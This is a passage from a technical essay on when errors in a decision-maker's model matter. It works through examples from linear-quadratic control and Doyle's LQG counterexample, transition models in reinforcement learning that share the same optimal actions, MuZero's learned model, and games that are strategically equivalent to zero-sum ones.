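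Other systems tolerate much less error. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes one with a = 1.05 and b = 1 in which control is heavily penalized, with a cost of x² + 1,000u². If the designer estimates a at 1.01, the resulting gain is about 0.042. With this gain, deviations shrink by about 3 per cent per period in the model but grow by almost 1 per cent per period in the true system, so the true cost is infinite. This error of 0.04 is smaller than the error of 0.1 that barely raised the cost for the boat's autopilot. When control is heavily penalized, the best controller does little more than keep the system stable, so a small error can make it unstable.

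The quadratic limit therefore holds only within some distance of the true parameters, and no single distance works for all systems. For example, if a boat has a = 1 and its true b is tiny but estimated as 0, no controller can keep the boat near the line in the model, however small the error in b.

The available theorems also understate how large an error is safe, often greatly. For the boat, the general formula of Mania and colleagues applies only to errors below about 0.0006, and it limits the loss to about 2.8 million times ε², when the actual multiple is 2.1. For the system with heavily penalized control, a theorem that Fujinami and colleagues cite guarantees stability only if the error is below 2 × 10⁻¹³, but the estimate can be too low by about 0.034 before the controller fails. The theorems establish how the loss shrinks with the error, but a designer cannot use their constants to decide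 whether a particular estimate is good enough.

A design that allows for parameter errors can be much safer when data is scarce. In simulations of a system with three states, Fujinami and colleagues found that controllers designed for a range of models stabilised the system with fewer experiments than certainty equivalence needed. With plenty of data, no method can approach the lowest possible cost at a faster rate than certainty equivalence.

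### Acting on an estimate of the state

So far we have assumed that the autopilot receives the boat's exact state, but it usually has only noisy sensor readings, which may cover only part of that state. It can estimate the state with a Kalman filter, which predicts the next state from the model and the autopilot's own commands, then corrects the prediction when a new reading arrives. If the system is linear, the costs are quadratic and the noise is normally distributed, the best controller treats the filter's estimate as the true state and applies the usual gain. Control theorists call this the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) problem. Certainty equivalence is again exact, provided the model is right.

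It also requires that actions do not affect the quality of the readings. *Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations* (Maynard-Zhang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studies a system in which each reading is proportional to the action multiplied by the state, plus noise. When a certainty-equivalent controller's estimate of the state is close to zero, it takes a very small action. The reading is then almost pure noise, so the estimate stays close to zero even if the true state does not.

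They compare this controller with a fixed plan that ignores all readings. When readings are moderately informative, the certainty-equivalent controller beats the fixed plan by no more than a constant amount, however long it runs. A controller that occasionally takes a larger action to get a clear reading gains an advantage over the fixed plan that grows in proportion to time. Certainty equivalence can therefore fall behind this second controller by an unlimited total amount, even though every parameter of the model is correct. If readings are informative enough, the certainty-equivalent controller's advantage over the fixed plan also grows steadily.

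*Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems* (Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) derives upper limits on the loss from treating an estimate as the true state of a nonlinear system with partial observations. The limits hold for any estimation method but require costs and dynamics that change smoothly.

### Doyle's counterexample

In the ordinary LQG problem, where the readings do not depend on the actions, the remaining danger is a wrong parameter. A controller's gain margin is the range of factors by which the effect of its commands can differ from the model before the system becomes unstable. When the controller observes the full state in continuous time, standard designs have a large guaranteed margin. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows that no margin is guaranteed when a Kalman filter has to estimate the state.

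The counterexample has two states and one control, and time runs continuously. The states change at the rates

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + mu + w

The same noise w, with intensity σ, disturbs both states. The sensor measures only x₁, with noise of intensity 1. The cost is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², so q is the weight on deviations relative to control. The multiplier m is the true strength of the actuator, and the model uses m = 1.

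The optimal controller for the model sets u to −f times the sum of the two estimated states, where f = 2 + √(4 + q). The filter corrects both estimates by d times the difference between the actual and predicted readings, where d = 2 + √(4 + σ). Combining the system, the filter and the controller gives a polynomial equation whose solutions determine whether disturbances die out. The system can be stable only if the polynomial's constant term is positive:

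1 + (1 − m)df > 0, which means that m < 1 + 1/(df).

If q and σ are both 12, f and d are both 6, and the system becomes unstable when the actuator is more than 1/36, or 2.8 per cent, stronger than the model assumes. This limit falls to 0.7 per cent when q and σ are both 96, and to 0.01 per cent when they are both 9,996. Larger values can make it arbitrarily small. Even with q and σ close to zero, the limit is only 6.25 per cent.

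The system is this fragile because the controller cannot observe both states directly. If it could, the same gains would keep the system stable for every m above 2/f. Since f is always more than 4, the system would stay stable even if the actuator were half as strong as expected or a thousand times stronger. But the controller relies on the filter's estimates, and the filter uses the model to predict the effect of each command. When the actuator is stronger than expected, the prediction is wrong, and the controller responds to the faulty estimate with another command whose effect the filter also mispredicts. Large values of f and d amplify this error each time it goes around the feedback loop.

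The quadratic loss result is consistent with Doyle's counterexample, even though Mania and colleagues prove it for LQG problems as well. They work in discrete time, but the consistency does not depend on that. Their theorem applies only if ε is below a threshold that depends on the system and its optimal controller. One factor in the threshold is 1/Γ¹¹, where Γ is 1 plus the size of the largest matrix in the problem, including the controller and filter gains. If Γ is 10, this factor is 10⁻¹¹. In a sequence of problems like Doyle's, the gains grow without limit, so the range of errors covered by the theorem shrinks towards zero. For each fixed problem, sufficiently small errors still cause only a quadratic loss, but Doyle showed that there is no minimum tolerance shared by every LQG controller.

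Doyle concluded that engineers have to test the margins of each design, and also suggested designing the filter with fictitious noise, which makes its model deliberately wrong. In the counterexample with q equal to 1, the designer could assume that the noise affects only x₂, where the control acts, and is a million times as intense as the sensor noise. The system then remains stable with an actuator from about half to about six times its expected strength. This controller is not optimal in the original model, but it tolerates far larger errors in that model than the optimal controller does.

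## Different transition models with the same optimal actions

In the bus engine example, the same policy is optimal whatever the wear probability, but this depends on the prices. If a replacement cost 0.6 instead of 0.5, replacing a worn engine would be optimal when the wear probability is 0.5, but not when it is 1. In *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, Batra (2026) worked out which transition tables have the same optimal actions whatever the rewards are.

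The rewards here may depend on the state and the action, written r(s,a). Two tables are optimal-action equivalent for this class of rewards if, for every such reward, they have the same optimal actions in every state. Batra proved that tables P and Q with the same states, actions and discount factor γ are equivalent in this sense exactly when

Q(s,a) = (P(s,a) + (1/γ) e_s(L − I)) L⁻¹

for one invertible matrix L whose rows each sum to 1. P(s,a) is the row of P for state s and action a, I is the identity matrix, and e_s(L − I) is the row of L − I that belongs to state s. The same L has to work for every state and action.

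### One machine, two tables

Suppose a factory manager decides each week whether to run a machine gently or hard. Running it hard earns more, but running it gently leaves time for repairs, so the machine is more likely to be good rather than worn the following week. The discount factor is 0.8, P is the true table, and L has rows (1.1, −0.1) and (0.2, 0.8).

For a good machine, the row of L − I is (0.1, −0.1). Dividing it by 0.8 gives (0.125, −0.125), and adding the true row for gentle use, (0.5, 0.5), gives (0.625, 0.375). Multiplying by L⁻¹ then gives (17/36, 19/36), the corresponding row of Q. The same steps produce the other three rows. The table shows only the chance of a good machine next week, since the rest of each row is the chance of a worn one. Action values again assume optimal choices after the first week.

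| Machine and use | Reward | Chance of a good machine next week, P | The same chance, Q | Action value, P | Action value, Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, gentle | 5 | 1/2 | 17/36 | 15.0 | 15.5 |
| Good, hard | 6 | 1/5 | 5/36 | 14.8 | 15.3 |
| Worn, gentle | 0 | 2/5 | 1/2 | 9.6 | 10.6 |
| Worn, hard | 1.6 | 1/10 | 1/6 | 10.0 | 11.0 |

Under both tables, the manager should run a good machine gently and a worn one hard. The margins are also the same, 0.2 for a good machine and 0.4 for a worn one. A manager who plans with Q therefore loses nothing, although all four of its rows are wrong, the worst by 0.2 in total absolute difference. For an error of that size, even the tight version of the simulation lemma guarantees only that the loss is at most 17, when no policy can be worth more than 30.

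Q still predicts poorly. It overstates the value of the optimal policy by 0.5 when the machine starts out good and by 1 when it starts out worn. It also predicts that the machine will be good in 24 per cent of weeks in the long run under this policy, when the true figure is 17 per cent. A manager who used Q to decide how many spare parts to stock would order the wrong number.

### Why a single matrix relates the two tables

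Batra's proof uses rewards that make every action equally good. Pick any number v(s) for each state and set

r(s,a) = v(s) − γP(s,a)v

where P(s,a)v is the average of v over the next states. An action that leads to better states earns correspondingly less now, so all actions tie under P, and each state s is worth v(s). If Q has the same optimal actions, all actions must tie under Q as well, with some other values w. Every policy is then optimal under Q and has the value w, so for every policy π

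(I − γQ^π)w = (I − γP^π)v

where P^π and Q^π contain the rows for the actions that π chooses. Solving this for one policy gives w = Lv, with L = (I − γQ^π)⁻¹(I − γP^π). Since w is the same for every policy, so is L. Reading the equation one row at a time gives the formula.

In the machine example, let v be 1 for a good machine and 0 for a worn one. The rewards that produce a tie under P are 0.6 for gentle use and 0.84 for hard use of a good machine, and −0.32 and −0.08 for a worn one. With these rewards, the two actions also tie under Q, at 1.1 for a good machine and 0.2 for a worn one, which are the entries in the first column of L.

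In the other direction, the formula implies that replacing P with Q and v with Lv adds the same amount to the value of every action in a state, so the best action stays the same. In the table above, this amount is 0.5 for a good machine and 1 for a worn one. For any policy the manager follows, the gain from deviating once and then returning to it is also equal under both tables. Therefore, if two tables have the same best actions for every reward, those actions are also better than the alternatives by the same amounts under both.

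With n states and no zero probabilities, the tables near a given table that match it form a family with n(n − 1) dimensions. If every state has m actions, the set of all tables has mn(n − 1) dimensions. The family therefore has two dimensions out of four for the machine, and 90 out of 450 for a problem with ten states and five actions. With two or more actions per state, the family has no volume within the full set, just as a line has no area. Random sampling errors will therefore almost never produce a matching table, the special case in which the theorem shows that errors are harmless for all these rewards.

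The machine's two tables satisfy the formula only when γ is 0.8. At any other discount factor, their optimal actions differ for some rewards. Even when γ is 0.8, the ranking of suboptimal policies can differ between the tables. Suppose the rewards are 2 and 3.2 for gentle and hard use of a good machine, and 1 and 2 for a worn one. Running the machine hard in all conditions is optimal under both tables. But suppose company rules allow only two policies: running the machine gently when good and hard when worn, or hard when good and gently when worn. Starting from a good machine, these policies are worth 10 and 9.93 under P, but 10 and 10.12 under Q, so a manager who plans with Q picks the wrong one.

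### Rewards that reveal the difference

Two transition models that share optimal actions can stop doing so if the reward depends on the next state, because the transition probabilities then affect the immediate reward as well as future rewards. Suppose hard use of a worn machine gives a reward of 0.2, while gentle use gives 3 if the machine becomes good and −2 if it stays worn. All other rewards are zero.

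Gentle use of a worn machine earns an average of 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 2 = 0 under P, but 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5 under Q. A manager who plans with Q therefore runs worn machines gently and expects a value of 1.72 starting from a worn machine. The policy's true value is 0, while running the machine hard every week would have been worth 0.91.

Batra proved that such rewards together determine every row of the table for states with at least two actions. A wrong row can go undetected only if its state has a single action and a reward for visiting that state would never change the best action in any state.

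Optimal actions reveal less about the transition model when rewards depend only on the current state than when they also depend on the action. In one of Batra's two-state examples, action b is more likely than action a to lead to state 1, wherever the agent starts. In one transition table, b raises that chance by 0.4 from state 0 and by 0.2 from state 1. In the other, the increases are 0.1 and 0.3. Whatever the exact probabilities, b is always best if state 1 has a higher reward than state 0, and a is always best if it has a lower one. The probabilities would matter if taking b itself reduced the reward, because the agent would then have to weigh that reduction against the size of the increase.

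### When only one reward counts

Many agents pursue only one reward, and for them far more transition tables give the same optimal actions. Batra leaves open what happens when two tables fit the formula only approximately, but for a fixed reward there is a simple condition. The action gap of a state is the difference in value between its best and second-best actions. If the model's action values in that state are all wrong by less than half the gap, the best action stays best, because the fall in its value and the rise in any other action's value add up to less than the gap.

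For a good machine with the original rewards, the gap is 0.2, so errors below 0.1 are safe. This condition is demanding, because the older simulation lemma guarantees such small errors only if every row of the table is within about 0.0017 of the truth. But errors don't have to be this small to be safe, since the much larger errors under Q cancel.

If the errors are larger than half the gap, the agent may choose the wrong action. As in the 2e inequality, if no action value is wrong by more than η, the chosen action is at most 2η worse than the best one. Repeated over time, such choices reduce the return by at most 2η/(1−γ) in total. When the actions in a state have nearly equal values, a model can therefore easily give the wrong action, but a single mistake loses little.

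### Training a model to get values right

If some prediction errors are harmless, a model with limited capacity should not use that capacity to remove them. The usual way to fit a model is to maximise the probability of the observed transitions, which penalises errors whether or not they affect a decision. Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2017), in *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, called this overkill and proposed a training objective that takes the value function into account, so that a wrong prediction of the next state does not matter if the predicted state has the same value as the true one. *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* explains that even a small error can be serious where the value changes sharply between nearby states.

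Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a definition. A Bellman update takes a policy and any function v of the state, and returns the expected reward of the policy's next action plus γ times the average of v at the next state. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same update for every policy and function in those sets.

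Adding a policy or a function to the sets that define equivalence can remove models from the equivalent class but never add any. If the rewards are known, only the true transition table remains when there are as many suitably independent policies as actions and as many independent functions as states. For a problem with ten states and five actions, that takes five policies and ten functions.

Planning uses only some functions, so a model doesn't need to give correct updates for all of them. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) requires only that the model give each policy its true value. Suppose the bus company's records include the colour of each bus, which affects neither earnings nor wear. A model in which buses change colour at random still gives every policy its true value, so it meets this requirement. It would fail the stricter one, because it gives the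 wrong update for a function that is 1 for red buses and 0 for others.

If a model gives the correct value for every deterministic policy, any policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the true environment. This guarantee can fail if the value of even one policy is wrong, because that policy may be the only optimal one. The bus manager who underestimates what a worn engine earns has this problem, because the mistake leads him or her to undervalue "never replace".

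Value equivalence and optimal-action equivalence are different tests of whether a model is harmless. The machine's two tables have the same optimal actions but are not value equivalent, even for the optimal policy and its own values. Given the true values of 15 and 10, the update for a good machine returns 15 under P and 14.9 under Q. The bus model with random repainting is value equivalent for the company's current rewards, but if an advertiser started paying for red buses, the manager would need to know how long the paint lasts.

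### MuZero

MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, is the best-known program that plans with a model of this kind. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, searched through possible moves with a perfect simulator of the game's rules. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how MuZero removed the need for this simulator by learning a model for the search. MuZero matched AlphaZero's superhuman play in Go, chess and shogi, and outperformed earlier programs on Atari video games.

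MuZero has three learned functions. The first encodes the current observation as a list of numbers, called the latent state. The second takes a latent state and an action and predicts the reward and the next latent state. The third takes a latent state and predicts its value and the probability that MuZero will choose each action, called the policy prior. To choose a move, MuZero builds a tree of possible action sequences in the latent space. It explores more where the policy prior or estimated values are high, then favours the action it has explored most.

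During training, MuZero runs its model through the actions from a stretch of real play. It adjusts all three functions so that the predicted rewards match the real ones, the predicted values match later rewards and search results, and the policy prior matches the search's choices. The latent state doesn't have to contain enough information to reconstruct the screen. Grimm and colleagues showed in 2021 that, under mild assumptions, reducing MuZero's training error also reduces an upper bound on the errors in its policies' values.

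But that training covers only the policies that MuZero has followed. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested what this means for other policies, using 30 agents trained to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a simulated spacecraft and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. Even for an agent's own policy, the model's forecasts of total reward were accurate only over a few steps and got worse over longer horizons.

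They then ranked every possible sequence of eight actions in the pole task, and of four actions in the other two, by how likely the agent was to take it. The model's error was larger for less likely sequences. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training were also inaccurate for the policies that the same agents followed later. This limits how much planning can help, since a search is unlikely to find a better policy if the model underestimates its value.

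To isolate the model's contribution, He and colleagues replaced the learned values in the search with simulated play inside the model. They then removed the policy prior, so the search treated all actions alike. This unguided search failed completely in the spacecraft and Breakout tasks. It worked to some extent in the pole task, but much less well than the same search with the true dynamics. With the policy prior restored, planning in the learned model beat the prior alone by a limited margin in the pole and spacecraft tasks, but not in Breakout.

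Besides saving computation, the prior keeps the search close to familiar actions, where the model is most accurate. He and colleagues suspect that MuZero's model may help mainly by giving the system a richer way to represent values and policies. They tested three fairly simple tasks without randomness, and the complete system, with its learned values, performed substantially better than the policy prior throughout training. Their results show that a model trained for value equivalence is not necessarily value equivalent, even for the policy that produced the data.

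### Recovering the model from values or behaviour

One way to test whether an agent that can pursue many goals must know how its environment works is to try to reconstruct the transition table from the agent alone. Action values reveal far more about the table than optimal actions do. In the machine example, the rewards and the four action values under P are enough to calculate the whole table. Hard use of a good machine has a value of 14.8 and earns 6 now, so with a discount factor of 0.8, the average value next week must be 8.8/0.8 = 11. Since the two conditions have values of 15 and 10, the chance that the machine is still good next week is 0.2. Action values for a single reward function therefore determine the table here, but the optimal actions for every reward function r(s,a) do not.

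*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) examines how many goals, or reward functions, are needed in general to determine the transition model. If actions have random outcomes, each goal gives one equation for the unknown next-state probabilities of each state and action, so having as many goals as states gives enough equations for almost any choice of rewards. If every action has a single certain outcome, one goal is normally enough, because one only has to find the next state whose value fits the equation. This fails when the goal gives two states the same value. In a maze with one exit, for example, two squares at the same distance from the exit have the same value, so one cannot tell from the values which of them a move leads to.

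Extra policies and discount factors cannot always replace extra goals. For any number of states from four upwards, Letcher and colleagues constructed environments in which no single reward function of the state is enough to determine the transition table, even if one knows the value of every policy at every discount factor.

The P-learning method starts from a guess about the dynamics and adjusts it until each action value equals the expected reward plus the discounted value of what follows. In tests with agents in FourRooms, a grid of four connected rooms, it needed only one goal to recover the dynamics almost perfectly when moves were deterministic. It needed four goals when wind could push the agent off course, and 20 when the agent could be teleported.

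In Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, they trained agents on only four target positions for the fingertip. The agents' action values were inaccurate, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the error of the recovered model was only 0.00012. Policies trained entirely inside the recovered model were close to optimal for three new goals. One of these was to reach a given joint velocity, which no training goal had rewarded. The theorems do not guarantee this result, because they require far more goals when states are continuous.

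These results do not show that learned values can replace a model in general. The method requires the agent's action values and full observation of the state, and Letcher and colleagues did not test it on very large discrete environments.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, use only the agent's choices. Their goals are sequences of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching a certain state and then getting a certain result from a certain action. They assume that, for each goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. From the policy of such an agent, one can recover every transition probability p with an error of at most

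√(2p(1−p)/((n−1)(1−δ)))

In the proof, the agent chooses between two incompatible ways to meet a goal. For example, it can try to get a certain result from an action at most k times in a series of attempts, or more than k times. A competent agent picks the likelier option, so we can estimate the probability of that result from the value of k at which the agent's choice switches. If the true probability is 0.5 and the agent handles sequences of 51 sub-goals optimally, the error is at most 0.10. If the agent is only guaranteed to succeed half as often as the best possible agent, the error is at most 0.14.

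This is consistent with Batra's result that many transition tables share the same optimal actions for every reward r(s,a). The goals used here can require a particular outcome from a particular action, much like rewards that depend on the next state. Richens and colleagues also proved that one can learn nothing about the transition probabilities from the policy of an agent that is optimal only for immediate outcomes. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, they recovered the transition table with a low average error even though the agents failed completely at some goals. The theorem shows that the environment's dynamics can be reconstructed from the policy, but not that the agent uses a model to plan.

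### More tasks leave fewer harmless errors

*Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) directly tests how the task determines which errors are harmful. In a small grid world, an agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. Six of the 12 numbers that describe the state matter for this task, including the agent's position and whether the door is open. The other six describe distractions, such as a coloured light and randomly moving objects.

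In one experiment, an agent planned using versions of a perfect model with noise added to their predictions. When the noise affected only predictions about the distractions, the agent succeeded in 97 per cent of attempts, as often as with the perfect model. Another model had almost the same total error, but most of its noise affected the numbers relevant to the task, and the agent succeeded in only 37 per cent of attempts. Small errors in the agent's position did no harm, because the planner rounded positions to the nearest square. As with the action gap, performance fell only when errors were large enough to change a decision.

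Averages can also hide a decisive error. A neural network trained on 12,000 random moves had rarely seen the agent pick up the key, and it never learned that doing so lets the agent open the door. The agent never reached the goal using this network, although noisy models with similar total error had a 97 per cent success rate. Counting only errors in the relevant numbers did not solve the problem. The learned model with the lowest error by that measure led to success in 4 per cent of attempts, because its simulated sequences drifted into situations unlike its training data.

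Wang and colleagues then added a second task in which the colour of the light, irrelevant to the first, determined which of two squares was the goal and which was a hazard. With a model that predicted the colour noisily, success fell from 97 per cent on the original task to 82 per cent on the new one. With a model that had similar noise in another distraction, irrelevant to both tasks, success was still 97 per cent.

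Fewer wrong models are harmless when a policy must serve more tasks, and a model that works well for one task may be useless for the next. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) therefore proposes that evaluators state in advance which policies, value functions and outcomes a model should support, and judge its accuracy only against those. A modeller who cannot list the future tasks must instead predict the transitions.

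## A player who treats a positive-sum game as zero-sum

When an agent's reward depends on what other people choose, its model can be wrong about their interests as well as about the physical world. A common mistake is to treat a positive-sum game, in which all players can gain, as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain equals the other's loss.

A normal-form game lists the players, each player's actions, and every player's payoff for each combination of actions. All players choose at once. They may use a mixed strategy, which randomises over their actions, and they then care about their average payoff. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

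A maximin strategy gives a player the highest average payoff they can guarantee, whatever the other players do. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that maximin strategies are equilibrium strategies in two-player zero-sum games. A player who knows their own payoffs but wrongly assumes that the opponent's are the exact opposite will therefore play a maximin strategy.

### Different payoffs, same best responses

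In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player gets 2 more points by defecting than by cooperating if the other cooperates, and 1 more if the other defects, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

Subtracting 3 from a player's payoff whenever the other player cooperates lowers the payoffs of both the player's options equally, so defecting is still better by 2 or by 1. But mutual cooperation now gives each player 0, less than the 1 from mutual defection. A player who confused the two games would defect in both and lose nothing by the mistake. A mediator who mistook the original game for the new one would advise the players against a binding agreement to cooperate, even though it would triple their payoffs.

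Two games are strategically equivalent if each player's payoffs in one differ from those in the other only by amounts set by the other players' actions. Players then have the same best responses to every pure or mixed strategy in both games, so the equilibria are also the same. Behaviour transfers from one game to the other but judgements of welfare do not, much as Batra's transition tables have the same optimal actions but different values.

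A zero-sum model can therefore give exactly the right behaviour in a positive-sum game. *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (2016) gives contests as an example of games equivalent to zero-sum ones. Suppose two firms lobby for a contract worth 100, and each wins with probability equal to its share of the total spending. In equilibrium, each spends 25 and earns 25 on average. If each spent only 5, both would earn 45, so the game is not zero-sum. But if we add the rival's spending to each firm's payoff and subtract 50, the two payoffs sum to zero in every outcome, and no best response changes. A firm that believed in this zero-sum version would still spend the right amount, but it would see no benefit in a spending cap.

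Such conversions can also help with computing equilibria, which is easy in zero-sum games but can be very hard in general. *Rank Reduction in Bimatrix Games* (Heyman and Gupta, 2019) therefore looks for simpler games that are strategically equivalent to a given one.

### Weaker kinds of equivalence

Some changes to the payoffs preserve best responses in one game but not in another. *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets* (Tewolde, 2021) considers rules that replace each payoff with a function of it, where the function may differ between players and outcomes. The only such rules that preserve best responses in every game multiply all of a player's payoffs by one positive number and then add amounts that depend only on the others' actions. These are also the only such rules that preserve the equilibria of every game.

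Squaring the payoffs, for example, is harmless in the prisoner's dilemma, because 25 is still more than 9 and 1 is still more than 0. But suppose a seeker earns 3 for finding someone in the house and 1 for finding them in the garden, and the other player hides in the house with probability 0.2. Searching the garden is better, with an average payoff of 0.8 against 0.6, but squaring the payoffs makes searching the house better, with 1.8 against 0.8.

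Morris and Ui (2003), in *Best Response Equivalence*, studied three relations between games. The strictest allows only the changes that Tewolde found to be always safe. A looser one requires that the same switches between actions be improvements in both games, whatever a player believes about the others. The loosest, best-response equivalence, requires only that the best actions be the same, so the ranking of inferior actions can change. Many games are best-response equivalent to games of common interest, in which all players get the same payoff, without being potential games, the class that economists usually analyse in this way.

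The table shows a player's payoffs in four versions of the prisoner's dilemma. In the zero-sum version, each player cares only about the difference between the two original payoffs.

| Own action, other's action | Original | Minus 3 if the other cooperates | Zero-sum | Common interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defect, cooperate | 5 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0 | 0 | −5 | 2 |
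| Defect, defect | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The common-interest version is strategically equivalent to the original because adding 3 to a player's payoff when the other player cooperates, and subtracting 2 when the other defects, restores the original payoffs. The zero-sum version is only best-response equivalent, because defecting gains 5 whatever the other player does, instead of 2 or 1. A player could therefore see the prisoner's dilemma as pure conflict or as pure common interest and defect either way.

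*The graph structure of two-player games* (Biggar and Shames, 2022) compares games only by how each player ranks their own actions against each single action of the other player. By this standard, every game with two players and two actions each matches a zero-sum game, a potential game or both. Players can solve games that match both, such as the prisoner's dilemma, by repeatedly ruling out any action that is always worse than another. The standard ignores mixed strategies, so it would not show the change in the seeker's best response.

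### When one player can commit first

Strategic equivalence relies on each player taking the others' actions as given, so it can fail if one player's choice influences another's. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (Leonardos and Melolidakis, 2018) illustrates this with two games that differ only in the leader's payoffs when the follower plays Right.

| Leader's action, follower's action | Leader's payoff, first game | Leader's payoff, second game | Follower's payoff, both games |
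|---|---|---|---|
| Top, left | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Top, right | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Bottom, left | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Bottom, right | 9 | 1 | 9 |

When the players choose at the same time, top is always better for the leader, and the follower's best response to top is left. Both games therefore have the same single equilibrium, in which each player gets 3.

Suppose the leader can commit to a mixed strategy that the follower observes before choosing. If the leader plays top with a probability just below one third, the follower does better with right. In the first game, this earns the leader almost 9.33 and the follower about 6.33. In the second game, the same commitment would earn the leader only 1.33, so the leader does best by committing to top, which earns 3. The leader's payoffs in the two games differ by an amount that depends only on the follower's action, which the leader can influence by committing.

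Repetition can break the equivalence for the same reason. Suppose your opponent in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates until you defect and then defects forever. With a discount factor of γ, cooperating forever is worth 3/(1 − γ) and defecting from the start is worth 5 + γ/(1 − γ), so cooperating is better if γ is above 0.5. In the version that subtracts 3 when the other player cooperates, cooperating forever is worth 0 and defecting is better for every γ.

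### When every payoff is nearly right

Modellers who estimate payoffs from data or simulations rarely get a game that is exactly equivalent to the true one. Suppose instead that every payoff in the model is within ε of the truth. Averages over mixed strategies are then also within ε. Take an equilibrium s of the model, and let one player consider switching to another strategy d while the others stay put. Write u for this player's true payoff and û for the payoff in the model. Then

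u(d) ≤ û(d) + ε ≤ û(s) + ε ≤ u(s) + 2ε

This is the 2ε argument applied to each player in turn. The middle step holds because s is an equilibrium of the model. No player can therefore gain more than 2ε by changing only their own strategy, so s is a 2ε-equilibrium of the true game.

*Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (2019) also proves the converse, that every equilibrium of the true game is a 2ε-equilibrium of the model. An analyst who finds all of the model's 2ε-equilibria therefore misses no true equilibrium, but some of them may be only 4ε-equilibria of the true game. *Exploiting Extensive-Form Structure in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2023) shows that if the analyst solves the model only approximately, so that a player could still gain up to γ there by changing strategy, a player could gain at most 2ε + γ in the true game.

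The survey *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024) gives a formula for the number of simulations needed to reach a chosen ε. With two players, ten actions each and payoffs between 0 and 1, about 1,800 runs of each of the 100 action combinations are enough to estimate every payoff to within 0.05, with 95 per cent confidence. With estimates that accurate, no player could gain more than 0.1 by deviating from the model's equilibrium.

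A 2ε-equilibrium may still be far from every exact equilibrium. In a prisoner's dilemma where defecting against a cooperator yields 3.01 instead of 5, mutual defection is still the only equilibrium. If a model puts this payoff at 2.99 and is otherwise correct, ε is only 0.02, but mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of the model. In the true game, a player gains just 0.01 by switching from mutual cooperation to defection, but the other player then drops from 3 to 0 and will want to defect as well, which leaves both with 1. The bound applies only to what one player gains by the first switch, so the losses that follow if others respond can be much larger.

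### Maximin players in positive-sum games

Economists have long thought that zero-sum thinking harms the people who engage in it. Adam Smith argued in 1776 that governments that saw trade as a contest harmed their own countries with measures such as tariffs. Armen Alchian in 1950 and Milton Friedman in 1953 added the evolutionary argument that competition eliminates firms that do not behave as if to maximise profit. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, call this the received view and challenge it by comparing people who play maximin in every game with people who play equilibrium strategies.

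One of their games is symmetric, with three actions and these payoffs:

| Own action | Other plays x | Other plays y | Other plays z |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| y | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| z | 8 | 4 | 3 |

In the only equilibrium, both players choose x half the time and y and z a quarter of the time each, and each earns 5.75 on average. The maximin strategy, which plays y with probability 5/8 and z with probability 3/8, guarantees 5.5, but two maximin players who meet earn 6.125 each. When a maximin player meets an equilibrium player, the maximin player gets 5.75 and the equilibrium player 5.625. If people meet at random, maximin players therefore earn more on average than equilibrium players in any mixed population, so evolution would favour the zero-sum thinkers.

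The maximin guarantee depends only on a player's own payoffs, so it holds no matter how wrong the player is about the opponent's payoffs. The equilibrium strategy guarantees less. It earns only 2.5 if the opponent always plays z, which is one of the opponent's best responses to that strategy.

But a player who knew that their opponent used maximin could do better than maximin by always playing y, which would earn 7.625. The zero-sum thinker earns 6.125 against the same opponent, so their transfer loss is 1.5.

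An example about arms spending helps explain why two cautious players can do well. Each side divides 100 units between arms and production, and the two sides share everything they produce in proportion to their arms. In equilibrium, both spend 50 on arms and get 50. A maximin player prepares for an opponent who spends everything on arms. The best reply to that opponent is to spend only 41.4, because so little output would be left to share. If both sides do this, they produce more and each gets 58.6.

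This example gives less support to the evolutionary part of the argument. When an equilibrium player meets a maximin player, the equilibrium player gets 59.4 and the maximin player gets 49.2. Equilibrium players thus earn more than maximin players against either type of opponent, so selection would eliminate maximin even though everyone would be better off if all used it.

### What holds across a class of equivalent games

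Hargreaves Heap and Seven also prove that the comparison between two maximin players' payoffs and two equilibrium players' payoffs can differ between strategically equivalent games. For any equilibrium of any finite two-player game, some equivalent game gives the players the same payoffs in that equilibrium and at least as much when both play maximin.

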